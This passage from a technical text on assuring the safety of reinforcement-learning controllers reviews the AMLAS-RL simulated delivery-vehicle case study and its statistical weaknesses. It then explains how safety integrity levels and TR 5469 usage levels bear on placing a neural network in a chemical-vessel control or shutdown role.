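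A committee can leave a subject out of a standard because experts disagree about it or because nobody has had time to write it down, and the scopes alone don't show which happened here. The gap analysis due in June 2027 should help to distinguish the two. If it adds a few objectives to ED-324 and keeps the rest, reinforcement learning was left out mostly for lack of time. If it has to replace the form of the requirements and the test data, lack of time was not the only reason. Researchers at the University of York had to change both when they tried a similar adaptation.

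### AMLAS-RL: plans in place of datasets

In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapt AMLAS, York's six-stage procedure for supervised learning, to networks that learn by trial and error. They demonstrate the result, AMLAS-RL, on a simulated delivery vehicle with enough energy for 250 time steps. The vehicle has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or spending too long in eight unsafe zones, which might be radioactive. The goal, obstacle and zones appear in random places on each mission.

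The safety requirements describe whole missions:

1. The vehicle reaches its goal with energy left in at least 60% of missions.
2. It spends no more than 20 time steps of a mission in unsafe zones.
3. It hits the obstacle in no more than 10% of missions.

Under AMLAS, developers would next translate the vehicle's requirements into requirements for the network, as they did for the stop-sign detector. Imrie and colleagues leave the vehicle's requirements unchanged because the network controls the whole vehicle. If it controlled only the steering, developers would still have to work out its share of each requirement. Imrie and colleagues also say engineers should judge sequences of actions, because it is hard to tell whether a single action is safe.

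AMLAS-RL changes the data stage most. It replaces the fixed training and test sets with three plans, because a network that learns by trial and error produces its own data.

The training plan specifies the network's training environment. In the example, the simulator places the objects at random and stops each run when the vehicle reaches the goal, hits the obstacle or has taken 500 steps. The 500-step limit is twice what the vehicle's energy allows in service, to give the network more chance to explore. The developers start with 500 runs and record the reward, collisions and time in unsafe zones.

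The developers run the internal test plan, which consists of 1,000 missions. A separate team writes the verification plan, which the developers do not see. That plan consists of 500 random missions, another 250 that begin only 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle, and a mathematical model of the vehicle's behaviour.

The usual standards for good data now apply to the simulator. It has to reproduce the real vehicle's movements accurately, cover the conditions in which the vehicle will work, and give the network the same kind of sensor readings it will get from the vehicle. The training plan also has to make the network revisit important situations often enough.

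The feedforward network receives 48 distance readings (16 each for the goal, the unsafe zones and the obstacle) and sets the speeds of two wheels. Its reward increases when the vehicle gets closer to the goal, and drops by 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and by 10 for a collision.

| | Requirement | 500 random missions | 250 starts near the obstacle | Mathematical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
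| Reaches goal with energy left | At least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Time steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 per mission | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average | 17.5 on average |
| Hits the obstacle | At most 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle generally meets its requirements but fails the first two when it starts near the obstacle. They advise the developers to return to the data stage and revise their plans. The procedure worked here because the independent team chose difficult starting points and found a weakness that the 1,000 internal missions had not revealed.

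### What the vehicle example leaves undemonstrated

The requirement limits every mission to 20 steps in unsafe zones, but the results are averages. If the vehicle spent no time in unsafe zones on half its missions and 31 steps there on the other half, the average would be 15.5, yet half the missions would break the limit. The developers should have reported the share of missions that exceeded 20 steps, and the requirement should have set a maximum for that share. The reward does not enforce the limit either, because it deducts no more for the 21st unsafe step than for the first.

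The team also ran too few missions to show that the success rate meets its 60% target. With 304 successes in 500 missions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56.5% to 65.1%, so the true rate could well be below 60%. If the true rate really is 60.8%, the team would need about 14,000 missions to place the whole interval above 60%. The evidence on collisions is better for random missions, where the observed rate of 5.4% is well below 10%. For starts near the obstacle, however, 19 collisions in 250 missions are compatible with a true rate slightly above 10%.

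These faults are easy to correct in a simulator. The results also suggest a problem that running more missions would not solve. In the random missions, 60.8% reached the goal and 5.4% hit the obstacle, so about a third must have run out of energy. Yet successful missions in the internal tests used an average of only 89 of the 250 available steps, so the failures were probably not just slow journeys. The vehicle may have got stuck or driven in circles, and the developers would need to examine individual trajectories to find out. Imrie and colleagues recommend recording sequences of behaviour, including signs that the network has found an unwanted way to increase its reward.

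The mathematical model adds less than it seems to. It keeps only the vehicle's energy, its distances from the obstacle and the unsafe zones, and whether it is travelling, has crashed or has arrived. The team estimated the chances of moving between these states from 5,000 simulated missions, and a program called PRISM used those estimates to calculate the probability of each outcome. Any error in the simulator also affects the model, so the model's close agreement with the other tests is little evidence of how a real vehicle would behave. That agreement also proves nothing about the network's behaviour in states that the missions did not reach.

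The published formulas swap two states, which shows how easily a requirement can be mistranslated. State 2 means that the vehicle has crashed and state 3 that it has arrived. As printed, the formula for the first requirement uses state 2 and so requires a crash in at least 60% of missions, while the formula for the third uses state 3 and allows arrival in at most 10%. The reported results fit the intended meaning, so the mistake is probably only in the printed text. In a real project, the same mistake in the program could produce a valid proof of the wrong property.

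Most importantly, the vehicle exists only in simulation. Imrie and colleagues can say that the simulator captures its movements perfectly because there is no real vehicle to compare it with. They plan to repeat the work with a physical robot, which will show how well the simulated evidence transfers. The targets are also very undemanding. A failure rate of 10% is the upper limit of SIL 1 for a function that rarely has to act. AMLAS-RL gives a designer a useful order of work and a form for the requirements, but the example does not show that a developer could collect enough evidence for a more dangerous task.

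### Deciding which function the network may hold

A designer can reduce the evidence needed by keeping the network out of the safety function. TR 5469 grades uses of AI by their effect on safety. At level A1, the AI is part of a safety-related system and may make decisions automatically. At A2, it is part of the system but makes no automatic decisions, as in diagnosis. Levels B1 and B2 are for AI that engineers use only during development. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, and at level D it is separate enough to have no effect.

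Suppose the network controls the steam valve of the chemical vessel in normal operation, and a separate thermometer and a conventional shutdown valve cut off the steam if the vessel gets too hot. The network is at level C because it affects how often the shutdown has to act.

That effect can be large. Say that the company tolerates one explosion in 10,000 years of operation, and that with the old controller the vessel reached the shutdown limit once in 20 years. The shutdown may then fail on at most

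(1/10,000) ÷ (1/20) = 1 in 500 occasions,

which is within SIL 2. If the network lets the vessel reach the limit once every two years, the shutdown may fail on only

(1/10,000) ÷ (1/2) = 1 in 5,000 occasions,

which requires SIL 3. Nobody has changed the shutdown equipment, but it is no longer good enough. And if the network needed the shutdown more than once a year, IEC 61508 would treat it as being in frequent use, and the hourly limits would apply.

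The evidence needed from the network is nevertheless modest. By the 3/*n* rule, six years of operation without reaching the limit would support a claim that the limit is reached less than once in two years. Six similar vessels could accumulate those six years of operation in one year. Each retraining restarts the count, so it may be cheaper to build the shutdown to SIL 3 from the start and then monitor how often each new version of the network triggers it.

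This arrangement depends on keeping the shutdown separate from the network. The shutdown needs its own valve as well as its own thermometer, because a steam valve worn out by the network's constant adjustments might not close when it has to. Engineers should also use conventional software to limit how far and how fast the network can move the valve, so that an assessor can check those limits line by line.

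| What the network does | What stays conventional | Evidence the designer has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Advises an operator | Alarms and the controls themselves | Accuracy, false alarms and delay, and whether operators respond correctly |
| Runs the plant in normal operation | Separate sensors, shutdown and limits on each action | How often the network triggers the shutdown, and how rarely the shutdown fails |
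| Recognises a hazard, such as a person near a machine | The logic and brakes that stop the machine | The static method, plus tests of consecutive misses with the whole machine |
| Controls the plant as part of the safety function | Backup controller and switch, wherever a backup can work | Requirements on whole trajectories, a checked plant model, and proof or test runs at the required integrity level |
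| Learns while in service | All of the above, and a tested version to return to | The evidence for its role, plus a demonstration that every change it could make is safe |

The designer can take less from existing standards further down the table. Operators and assessors know how to judge a shutdown valve, and the method for a recogniser is widely shared. For a network that controls the plant as part of the safety function, the designer has to choose the form of the requirements and defend that choice. AMLAS-RL can provide the order of the argument, and reachability analysis or runtime assurance can provide some of the evidence, but none of them determines how much evidence is enough.

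For a network without a backup, the amount of operating evidence needed can be prohibitive. Demonstrating SIL 2 in continuous use by counting failures alone would take three million failure-free hours, or 17 years for a company with 20 vessels. A mathematical proof could replace much of this evidence, but only if the network is small and the engineers know the plant well, in which case a conventional controller may well work too.

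The designer should also ask what benefit the network would bring. A network saved computation in the artificial pancreas and energy in Google's data centres. If a conventional controller already keeps the vessel at 80 °C, and the only expected gain is a slightly steadier temperature, the network is unlikely to justify the cost of its safety case.

A designer should not use the network for control if no conventional equipment can prevent the harm it could cause and nobody can collect the evidence to show that the network will not cause that harm. It may still be useful for other tasks. For the vessel, it could estimate how much scale has built up in the heating coil, so that staff know when to clean it, while the old controller keeps operating the valve.
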